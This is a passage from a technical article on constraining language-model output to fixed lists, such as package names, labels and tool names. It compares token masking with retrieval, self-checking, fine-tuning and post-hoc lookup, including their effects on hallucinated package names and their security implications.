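Without a mask, reasoning often made the label in the final answer harder to identify. On TREC, only 36.6% of Gemma3's answers after reasoning contained a recognizable label, and accuracy was 22.9%, compared with 63.6% when it answered directly. Masking the label raised accuracy after reasoning to 58.2%. The mask raised accuracy after reasoning in 17 of the 20 pairings of five models and four datasets.

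Reasoning did not always make masked answers more accurate. It raised accuracy on every dataset for both Qwen3 models, by 1.5 to 21.5 points, but lowered it in 11 of 12 cases for Mistral, Gemma3 and gpt-oss-20b, by up to 12.5 points. The 300-token limit may have cut some reasoning short, but the experiment did not test this. Because the effect varies by model, it is worth measuring on the model in question before generating the extra tokens.

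Letting a model reason before the constraint begins matters more on tasks with several steps. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters use part of their limited capacity for the format when they must fit their reasoning into JSON fields. On Nguyen and colleagues' last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned freely before the constraint began. The newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.9% and 92.8%, a much smaller gap.

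Schall and de Melo also added a field for reasoning before the answer, and accuracy fell for all eleven models. They limited answers on this task to 64 tokens. If that limit also applied with the added field, the reasoning may have left too few tokens for the answer.

Writing a free draft before the constrained answer avoids both problems. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 49.4% to 73.9% on school math problems with a strict JSON format. The draft makes the right answer more likely before the mask applies, so the mask has less to change.

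### When no entry fits

A masked model always returns an entry from the list, even when none fits. The four label sets can't be used to measure how often this causes errors, because every text has a correct label. CLINC150 was also designed to test requests outside its 150 intents, but Xu and Bouyarmane describe using only the intents.

Accuracy also hides a difference between two kinds of error. A program can detect an answer that isn't on the list and try again or ask a person. It cannot detect a wrong entry by checking the list. Subtracting accuracy from validity in Xu and Bouyarmane's results for Banking77 gives the share of each:

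| Model | Mask | Right label (%) | Wrong label (%) | No recognizable label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | no | 4.8 | 1.8 | 93.4 |
| | yes | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | no | 48.4 | 30.0 | 21.6 |
| | yes | 53.4 | 46.6 | 0 |
| Gemma3 12B | no | 71.6 | 28.2 | 0.2 |
| | yes | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0 |

Masking raised Qwen3-1.7B's share of correct labels by 20 points and its share of wrong labels by 73 points. If a wrong label sends a customer to the wrong department but an unreadable answer only triggers a second attempt, the unconstrained model may be better.

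The probabilities of the listed entries don't reveal the problem either. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested decision models, which return a probability for each of a set of choices instead of writing text. On lists with no correct choice, two of the three models answered every time, and their most probable choice had an average probability of 0.49 to 0.87. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they do after masking, so a choice can have a high probability just because the others are worse.

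### Adding a "none of these" entry

A developer can add an entry such as "none" to the list so that the model can decline, but the model may not use it. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested eleven models on multiple-choice questions that lacked the right answer, with instructions that allowed "none". The models still chose a wrong option in 12% to 97.5% of cases. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), wrong choices lost a point and the models were told that they could abstain. GPT-5-mini, which had answered 97.5% of the original questions correctly, still chose an invalid option 14.4% of the time. Neither test used a mask, so some of the tendency to choose a wrong option instead of declining comes from the models themselves.

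A mask can make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose the list contains numpy, scipy, h5py and "none", and a user asks for a package to read a file format that none of the three packages supports. Without a mask, the model's first token is "There" 50% of the time (for "There is no such package"), "Unfortunately" 20%, "h5" 12%, "none" 8%, "num" 5% and other disallowed tokens 5%. It therefore declines 78% of the time. The mask removes "There" and "Unfortunately", which begin the sentences the model would normally use to decline, and keeps "h5", "none" and "num". Rescaling raises their probabilities to 48%, 32% and 20%, so the model declines 32% of the time, and greedy decoding always picks h5py.

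Lee measured this effect with small Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. Each request came with ten tool names, and the prompt told the model to answer "None" if no tool applied. For half of the 400 requests, the right tool was missing from the ten. Lee compared three ways of answering:

- The model could write up to 256 tokens without a mask.
- The model could write freely but had to stop at the end of the first line.
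- The model had to stop there too, and a mask allowed only the ten names and "None".

Masked answers declined correctly less often than free answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 points, and no combination showed a clear improvement. For requests that needed a tool, the mask improved the choice of tool in all six.

The one-line limit and the mask had separate effects. For the smallest model in Korean, the limit lowered correct refusals by 20 points and the mask then raised them by 19.5, so comparing only the free and masked answers would have shown almost no change. In English, the mask lowered that model's correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5% and raised its correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0%. Of the 698 outputs that the mask turned into correct refusals, 545 had previously contained no readable answer.

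Lee also recorded how much probability the model gave to disallowed first tokens. Up to about 48%, this share did not predict the loss from masking, but above that the loss grew steeply. This suggests that a program could add up the probabilities of the allowed tokens before rescaling and let the model answer freely if they total less than about half. Lee did not test such a rule, and the threshold comes from three small models of one family.

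Adding an option to decline can also make a model decline when it shouldn't. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy on true-or-false questions by 19.8 points on average but barely changed multiple-choice results. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), the accuracy of a model that answers questions about images fell from 61.4% to 55.7% on one question set when "None of the above" was added. Models in that study declined reliably only when the wrong options came from unrelated subjects. A long package list usually contains something close to the request, so declining is rarely that easy for a model choosing from one.

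For an entry meaning that no package fits, a phrase with a space in it is safer than "none", which could be a real package name or share its first letters with one. Package names cannot contain spaces. Such an entry makes no sense inside an install command, though. PackMonitor starts its constraint after "pip install", when the model has already begun a command to install something. The model has to decline earlier, in the unconstrained text, or decide in a separate step whether any package fits.

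### Listed packages that are irrelevant or malicious

Even when the list contains the right entry, the model may choose another one. Dang and Ermon found that in function calls that fully satisfied their constraint, the model sometimes chose the wrong value from an argument's fixed set of permitted values instead of the correct default. If the list contains package names, this error gives the user working software for a different purpose, and they may notice only when the code fails.

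A malicious package is worse than a failed install, and a mask built from a full registry does little to stop one that is already registered. At the end of Churilov's six-month study, such a mask would have blocked the 2,257 invented names that nobody had registered, which pip could not have installed anyway, and allowed the 25 that people had registered. It would still have protected users if someone later registered one of the blocked names.

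A mask built from an older copy of the registry gives more protection than one built from a current copy. If an attacker registers a name in March, a mask built in January still blocks it. A developer could deliberately leave out packages less than a few months old, which gives the registry time to find and remove malware, but the model then can't recommend new packages. Leaving out recent packages also doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over an established one.

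Forcing a model to choose from a list of valid package names adds to the risk when an AI agent installs packages by itself. If the agent tried to install a nonexistent package, it would get an error message and could look for another. A masked command usually succeeds, so the package's code can run on the machine even if the package is unrelated to the task.

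## Masking compared with retrieval, self-verification and fine-tuning

Other methods also reduce the number of invented names. A developer can search the registry and put the results in the prompt, ask the model to check its own answer, or train the model further on examples with valid names. Unlike masking, these methods leave every token available. They change the logits, but e raised to any finite number is greater than zero, so softmax still gives each wrong token some probability. Invented names remain far more common in practice than this alone would explain, because a wrong name is often still the model's most probable choice.

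### How each method works

Retrieval searches a collection of documents for those closest to the request and adds them to the prompt. The search usually compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If a user asks for Protocol Buffers and the search returns the description of "protobuf", the prompt then contains the right name, which makes the model much more likely to output it.

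Retrieval can fail if the search misses the right document or if the model doesn't use what it reads. When Maninger and colleagues retrieved descriptions of web service calls, the right call was among the first five results for 95.2% of tasks. For the other 4.8%, the model had to rely on its memory, with unrelated documents in its prompt.

In self-verification, also called self-refinement, a second prompt asks the model to check its answer and correct it if necessary. The model has no registry to consult, so the check relies on the same learned associations that produced the name. If those associations made "google-protobuf" plausible in the first answer, the name will probably pass the check. *Names Can Hurt* describes the method as inexpensive and sometimes helpful, but prone to the errors it is meant to detect.

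Fine-tuning continues the model's training on chosen examples, in this case coding answers that contain only valid package names. It changes the model's parameters, so it doesn't require a longer prompt or a second model call. However, changing the parameters can also affect how the model does other tasks, and the examples cover only a small part of what users will ask.

### PackMonitor against retrieval and self-checking

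Liu and colleagues compared PackMonitor with these methods on five open models from 2023 and 2024, with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used HFuzzer, a testing framework in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, writes coding requests meant to provoke invented package names. They ran each combination of model and method for 1,000 rounds. In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of recommended packages that were invented, and the number after it is the percentage of answers with at least one invented package.

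| Model | No defense | Retrieval | Self-check | Retrieval and self-check | PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39 / 11.6 | 5.77 / 10.1 | 7.55 / 8.2 | 6.17 / 8.9 | 0 / 0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27 / 2.7 | 5.94 / 2.7 | 3.98 / 1.7 | 1.30 / 0.3 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25 / 1.8 | 3.33 / 1.7 | 1.95 / 0.9 | 2.54 / 1.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93 / 6.4 | 4.79 / 7.1 | 3.93 / 5.1 | 4.34 / 6.2 | 0 / 0 |
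| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71 / 8.2 | 5.15 / 9.0 | 4.22 / 7.0 | 4.76 / 8.9 | 0 / 0 |

Retrieval lowered the share of invented packages for four of the five models, but partly because the models recommended more packages. DeepSeek-Coder's recommendations rose from 1,847 to 2,288, while its invented packages fell only from 155 to 132. Llama 3 invented slightly more packages with retrieval (85) than without it (80). The number of different invented names also rose, from 74 to 87 for DeepSeek-Coder and from 38 to 56 for Llama 3, which gives an attacker more names to register.

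Self-checking lowered the rate for all five models, though they also recommended fewer packages. With both methods, CodeLlama's rate was 1.30%. Its invented packages fell from 63 to 3, but its real ones also fell from 941 to 228, so most of the improvement came from recommending far fewer packages, and the rate alone can be misleading. For Qwen2.5-Coder and both Llama models, combining the two methods did worse than self-checking alone.

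PackMonitor reached zero without suppressing recommendations. Compared with the unconstrained run, the masked run recommended between 6 and 44 fewer real packages for DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3, 72 more for Llama 3.1, and 573 more for CodeLlama. The test does not measure whether the extra packages were useful. For every model, PackMonitor took less time per reply than retrieval and self-checking together.

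### Why the masked rate is exactly zero

The zero follows from the experiment's setup, because Liu and colleagues used the same copy of PyPI to build the automaton and to decide which names counted as invented. Any name the mask allows is on that copy, so it can't count as invented. The measurement therefore tests whether the software works as designed. Any other result would have pointed to a bug, a name cut off by the token limit, or an install command the parser missed.

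The other rates depend on the models and prompts. A newer model might need retrieval less or use it better, and its rate might then approach zero. The masked rate would stay at zero for any model, even one that chose poorly among the real names. A check against a later copy of PyPI could still find a few names missing, because registries remove packages.

The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, a program that looks up each name after the model writes it. Such a program can also guarantee that no unlisted name reaches the user.

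### Retrieval in four languages

Djire and colleagues tested retrieval and self-checking on eight small models in four programming languages. Retrieval added five packages from the language's registry to the prompt, and self-checking ran for up to five rounds. The table gives the percentage of recommended packages that were invented, averaged over the eight models with equal weight.

| Language | Default sampling | Greedy decoding | Self-check | Retrieval |
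|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2 | 19.4 | 19.0 | 11.5 |
| JavaScript | 23.4 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 36.1 |
| Ruby | 35.1 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 11.7 |
| Rust | 38.2 | 34.7 | 33.4 | 13.3 |
| All four | 29.7 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 18.1 |

Retrieval helped much more here than in Liu and colleagues' test, except in JavaScript, where it made seven of the eight models worse. Gemma's 1-billion-parameter model went from 33.7% to 60.9%. Djire and colleagues suspect that the npm search index or the search settings caused this, and advise developers to test retrieval before relying on it.

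On average, self-checking did no better than greedy decoding, which needs no extra model calls. It worked best for Llama 3.1 8B, lowering its Python rate from 24.5% to 10.8%, but it raised DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's from 12.6% to 26.4%. The gains didn't reliably extend to complete programs, as opposed to lists of packages. With self-checking, the programs contained more package references, both real and invented.

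Djire and colleagues also put fabricated package names into the requests. The share of invented packages rose by up to 45 percentage points, and in Ruby it reached 80.9 to 95.2%. Retrieval and self-checking were more robust than methods that only change how the model picks tokens. None of those decoding methods used a mask. A mask would keep the fabricated name out of an install command, but it would make the model install a different package.

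### Fine-tuning lowers the rate but can damage the model

The reference measurement of fine-tuning comes from the 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, who fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama on answers without invented packages. The released fine-tuned models often failed to follow the output format that HFuzzer needs, so Liu and colleagues made the comparison on the 2024 study's coding tasks instead of using HFuzzer. The table also gives the share of HumanEval programming problems that each model solved.

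| Model | Version | Invented packages (%) | HumanEval solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | original | 16.14 | 72.6 |
| | fine-tuned | 2.66 | 45.7 |
| | PackMonitor | 0 | 72.6 |
| CodeLlama 7B | original | 26.28 | 18.3 |
| | fine-tuned | 10.27 | 4.3 |
| | PackMonitor | 0 | 18.3 |

Liu and colleagues write that they ran the released models themselves. But their DeepSeek-Coder results match the 2024 study's to two decimals, so the figures may come from that study. In that study, retrieval lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate only to 12.24%, and self-checking lowered CodeLlama's only to 25.51%. Fine-tuning therefore prevented far more inventions than either method, but it also cut DeepSeek-Coder's score on ordinary programming problems by more than a third.

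A newer training method seems to avoid most of this damage. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, describe adaptive unlearning, which trains a model on its own mistakes. The program repeats four steps:

1. The model answers coding prompts.
2. The program looks up every package name in the answers and labels it as valid or invented.
3. Training raises the probability of the valid names, lowers that of the invented ones, and holds all other tokens close to their old probabilities.
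4. The program rewrites the prompts to provoke new mistakes, so that the model doesn't just learn fixes for particular requests.

The loss function for the invented names, called negative preference optimization, compares the model with a frozen copy from before the training. If r is the probability that the current model gives an invented name, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives it, the loss simplifies to

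$$\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where β controls the strength of the pressure. At the start r is 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.10 once the name is ten times less likely than before. The pressure therefore eases off as the name becomes rare. Older methods that simply maximize the error on unwanted text keep pushing and can wreck the model. The loss reaches zero only if r does, which softmax doesn't allow, so the training makes invented names unlikely without excluding them.

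Adaptive unlearning reduced the rate of invented packages by 88% on new variations of the prompts, and the models scored about as well as before on standard coding tests. With the same reduction, a model that invented 5% of its packages would still invent 0.6%. The training labels also come from the registry. Churilov repeats a warning from Spracklen's group that if an attacker registers an invented name before the training, the program will label it as valid and the training will reinforce it.

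### What a small remaining rate means

A rate per package looks smaller than the risk over a whole project. If each recommendation is invented with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n recommendations include at least one invented name is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder invents 2.66% of the names it recommends, so the probability that 20 recommendations include at least one invented name is 1 − 0.9734²⁰, or about 42%. That probability rises to 64% at the 5.02% rate Churilov measured for GPT-5.4-mini, the weakest of the five leading models tested, and to 97% at the original DeepSeek-Coder's rate of 16.14%.

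Recommendations are not independent, so these numbers are somewhat too high for packages that come from the same conversation. In Liu and colleagues' test, CodeLlama's 63 invented names came from only 27 answers. Most of its answers contained no invented names, and the rest usually contained several.

Most invented names cause nothing worse than an error message, since people registered only about 1% of the names that Churilov followed for six months. But if 2.66% of recommended packages have invented names, a company whose developers try to install a million of them a year would encounter about 26,600 invented names. That is too many for a security team to check by hand, though a program could check them.

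### Checking the answer against the list

A program can extract the package names from a finished answer, look each one up, and ask the model for a new answer if any name isn't on the list. Like a mask, this guarantees that the program passes on only listed names, but it may reject every answer and end up with none.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the program needs 1/q attempts on average. An answer with n names succeeds only if every name is valid, so q is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the expected number of attempts when the program regenerates the whole answer each time. The last row uses the rate of the weakest small model in Djire and colleagues' test.

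| Invented names (%) | 1 name | 5 names | 20 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.66 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.71 |
| 5.02 | 1.05 | 1.29 | 2.80 |
| 16.14 | 1.19 | 2.41 | 33.8 |
| 47.9 | 1.92 | 26 | about 460,000 |

The program can avoid large numbers of retries by checking each name as soon as the model completes it and regenerating only that name if it is invalid. Even if 47.9% of generated names are invalid, producing 20 valid names then takes about 38 short attempts on average.

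Retrying adds very little work with a strong model. According to Churilov, 2.15 to 3.39% of the leading models' answers contained an invented name, so the average request would need at most 1.04 attempts. This is less work than PackMonitor's measured overhead, though a better-integrated mask would add almost none. Drawing new names until one is on the list also conditions the model's distribution on the list exactly, unlike local masking, but it is slow when the list is narrow, such as one with only a company's approved packages.

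The attempts are often not independent, though. In the 2024 study, 43% of the prompts that had once produced an invented name produced it again in all ten reruns. If the same held for a model that errs in 3.39% of its answers, about 1.5% of requests would still have no valid answer after ten attempts. With greedy decoding, every attempt would be identical. The program should therefore tell the model which name doesn't exist before retrying. The model then only has to propose another name, whereas in self-verification it also has to notice the error.

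The lookup takes almost no time if the program keeps the list in memory. Querying the live registry gives more current results, but a program that treats a timeout as proof of absence would reject good packages. Churilov's program counted a name as existing if the registry returned status code 200, as absent if it returned 404, and as unknown after any other result, such as a timeout or a server error.

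A check after generation can cover the whole reply, including the requirements files and the commands in prose that PackMonitor's parser skips. Import names can differ from package names, so checking import statements requires mapping one to the other. Churilov used an existing table for this. An earlier version of the study listed 127 names as invented by all five models, but 26 of them were correct imports of real packages.

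An attacker may already have registered a name that the model invents, so checking that a package is in the registry can't show whether it is trustworthy. *Names Can Hurt* describes a trained classifier that judges whether a package looks trustworthy from how many maintainers it has, how often people download it, and how closely its name resembles a known one.

A lookup with retries is enough when the model rarely errs, the user can wait for the checked answer, and the program has a sensible fallback if every attempt fails. A mask is better when the model often produces strings outside the list or when every answer must be on the list.

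### Replacing an invalid name with the nearest valid one

A program can also repair the answer by replacing an invalid name with the most similar one on the list. The usual measure of similarity is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. This fixes typing errors well. If the model writes "numpi", one substitution gives "numpy".

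Invented names are often not misspellings, and spelling is then a poor guide to what the user needs. If the model writes "scipydoc" and the list contains numpy, numpydoc, scipy and h5py, deleting the last three letters gives scipy and replacing the first three gives numpydoc, so both are three edits away. If the list contains protobuf and google-cloud, the closer match for "google-protobuf" is google-cloud, which is six edits away, while protobuf is seven. Masking can also lead to the wrong real package, but it takes the model's probabilities into account.

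Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, built a repair program for Python code that misuses real libraries. The program works without a language model:

1. It parses the code into a syntax tree and finds every library call.
2. It imports each library and lists the functions that the library really contains.
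3. If a call names a function that is not on this list, it substitutes the closest name by edit distance.
4. It also adds missing import statements and applies a few rules about meaning. For example, it changes `pd.read_excel` to `pd.read_csv` if the file name ends in ".csv".

The test set contained 200 short pieces of code that GPT-5 wrote for five libraries. The program detected 141 of the 161 faulty ones and raised no false alarms on the 39 correct ones. It repaired 124 of the faulty ones (77.0%) and processed the whole set in less than 0.2 seconds. With only 39 correct pieces, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. Khati and colleagues also chose the errors to match what the program targets, so the results don't show how often it would succeed on ordinary code.

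The repairs worked best for missing imports (97.9%) and less well for misspelled functions (70.0%). In some failures, the program chose the wrong function, for example by changing `np.arrya` to `np.array` when the task called for `np.mean`. The repaired code runs, so the error is harder to notice.

This approach does not work directly for invented packages, because a program can't import a library that doesn't exist. The approach would need the registry's list, which has hundreds of thousands of names that could be a near match. For a short list of distinct names, such as a company's tools, replacing a name is reasonable if the program accepts only matches within one or two edits and treats everything else as a failure.

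### Masks on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning and masking work on different parts of the problem, so a developer can use both. An early example is ToolDec, which Zhang, Li and colleagues built for models that call tools (*Don't Fine-Tune, Decode*, 2023). It uses a trie for the tool names and an automaton for each tool's arguments. They tested it on ToolEval, a benchmark with more than 10,000 public web services, using both an ordinary Mistral 7B and ToolLLM, a model of the same size that its developers had fine-tuned on data in the benchmark's format.

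| Model | Answers with syntax errors (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM | 44 | 64.5 |
| ToolLLM with ToolDec | 0 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B with ToolDec | 0 | 50.5 |

On one subset of the benchmark, where the models searched through several sequences of calls, ToolLLM made syntax errors in 44% of its answers even after fine-tuning. The mask removed these errors and raised Mistral's win rate against ChatGPT's answers from 0% to 52%, slightly above the 50.5% of ToolLLM with the same mask.

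Mistral gained so much because it had never produced a well-formed call without the mask. The result comes from 2023 models, and newer ones follow such formats far more often. ToolDec also used shorter tool descriptions, which a second model had rewritten to leave out the syntax rules. In a separate test, adding the rules back to the prompt made little difference, which suggests that the mask accounts for most of the gain.

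Specialized training can also weaken a model's other skills. In the comparison, ToolLLM solved 1.2% of a set of school math problems, while Llama 2's chat version, which comes from the same kind of base model, solved 23.1%.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) combined a trie with fine-tuning to predict customs codes in *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*. The international system has 5,612 six-digit codes. The first two digits of a code give its chapter, and the first four give its heading. The models had to choose a code based on the short cargo description of a container at the Port of Busan. The table gives the average accuracy of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

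| Method | Correct six-digit codes (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 14.02 |
| Prompt with a mask | 11.30 |
| Fine-tuned to pick one of the codes as a class | 27.65 |
| Fine-tuned to write digits with a mask | 62.65 |
| The same, with extra training on the code hierarchy | 63.98 |

The mask alone lowered the average because of how Kim and colleagues built it. It allowed only single-digit tokens, but the Llama and Phi models usually write several digits in one token. Without those tokens, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 11.28% to 1.54%. A mask built from a character trie would have allowed them. DeepSeek's model also failed, because it was trained to reason before answering and the mask prevented this. The mask raised accuracy for all six Qwen and Gemma models, which write one digit at a time, from an average of 17.4% to 19.9%.

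The mask was also active during fine-tuning. At each digit, the training compared only the digits that could still lead to a real code, so the models did not have to learn which codes exist. After fine-tuning, all of the models reached at least 54%, including those that had failed with the mask alone. The experiment did not include a model trained to write the digits without a mask, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the trie and how much from the training data.

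The port did not have the official codes, so it used codes from Gemini 2.5 Flash as the correct answers. The accuracies therefore measure agreement with another model, whose codes were sometimes guesses. For example, one description was only "neckbones", with no animal named, and Gemini treated it as pork.

The fine-tuned model's probabilities gave some warning of wrong codes. For the neckbones, the probability of the chosen digit fell to 0.38 where the code depends on the species. Kim and colleagues tried cutting each code off before the first digit with a probability below 0.6. This shortened 1,017 codes, removing a wrong ending from 508 and a right one from 360. With a hierarchical list like this one, a program can then pass on a reliable chapter or heading and leave the rest to a person.

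### Masks combined with retrieval

Retrieval helps the model find the right entry, and a mask keeps it from writing something that is not an entry. Maninger and colleagues tested both on their artificial web service tasks. Open models that had to choose both the address and the parameters got 13% of the calls right on average. Retrieval alone raised this to 22%, and the mask alone to 28%. Adding retrieval to the mask raised accuracy by a further relative 43%. The best result was 67%, from DeepSeek-Coder 33B with both, while the best model with the mask alone reached 50%.

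When the prompt already contained the right address and the models only had to fill in the parameters, retrieval made no difference by itself. Adding it to the mask lowered average accuracy by 14% in relative terms. The retrieved descriptions list every optional parameter, and many models used ones that the task did not need. For example, every call to one service accepts `opt_pretty`, a parameter that formats the response for human readers. It appeared in every description retrieved for that service, and the models often added it. A mask can't prevent this, because the parameter is valid.

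The combination was also less dependable across models. On 28 tasks from real code, where the models again had to choose the address, the mask alone lowered accuracy for 6 of 23 models, and the mask with retrieval lowered it for 9. Developers may therefore want to test their own model before combining the two.

A program could build the mask only from the retrieved entries, since a trie for a few names is quick to build. But if the search misses the right entry, the model cannot write it. With Maninger and colleagues' search, this would happen in 4.8% of tasks. If the program puts the retrieved entries in the prompt and builds the mask from the full list, the model can still choose an entry that the search missed.

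Self-checking might also work better after a mask than on its own, because the model would only have to judge whether a package suits the task, not whether it exists. The program could supply the package's description to help with that judgment. None of these studies tested this combination.

### Who can use each method

The choice often depends on what a developer can access.

| Method | What the developer needs | What to do when the list changes |
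|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | control over the prompt and a search index | update the index |
| Self-verification | a second model call | nothing |
| Fine-tuning | the model's weights or a provider's training service | train again |
| Mask | the logits or a provider's feature for structured output | rebuild the automaton |
| Lookup and retry | the finished text | reload the list |

Maninger and colleagues could not apply their constraints to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model. Without a mask, GPT-4o chose the right address and parameters in 58% of the artificial tasks, compared with 50% for the best open model with a mask alone. When the address was given, Code Llama 70B with a mask got 72% right, while GPT-4o got 59%. An open model with a mask can therefore be a serious alternative to a stronger closed one, depending on how much of the task consists of choosing from a specification.

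PyPI's list of package names is far too long for the providers' structured-output features. A developer who uses a hosted model can instead use retrieval to suggest real packages and a lookup to reject any name the model outputs that is not on the list.
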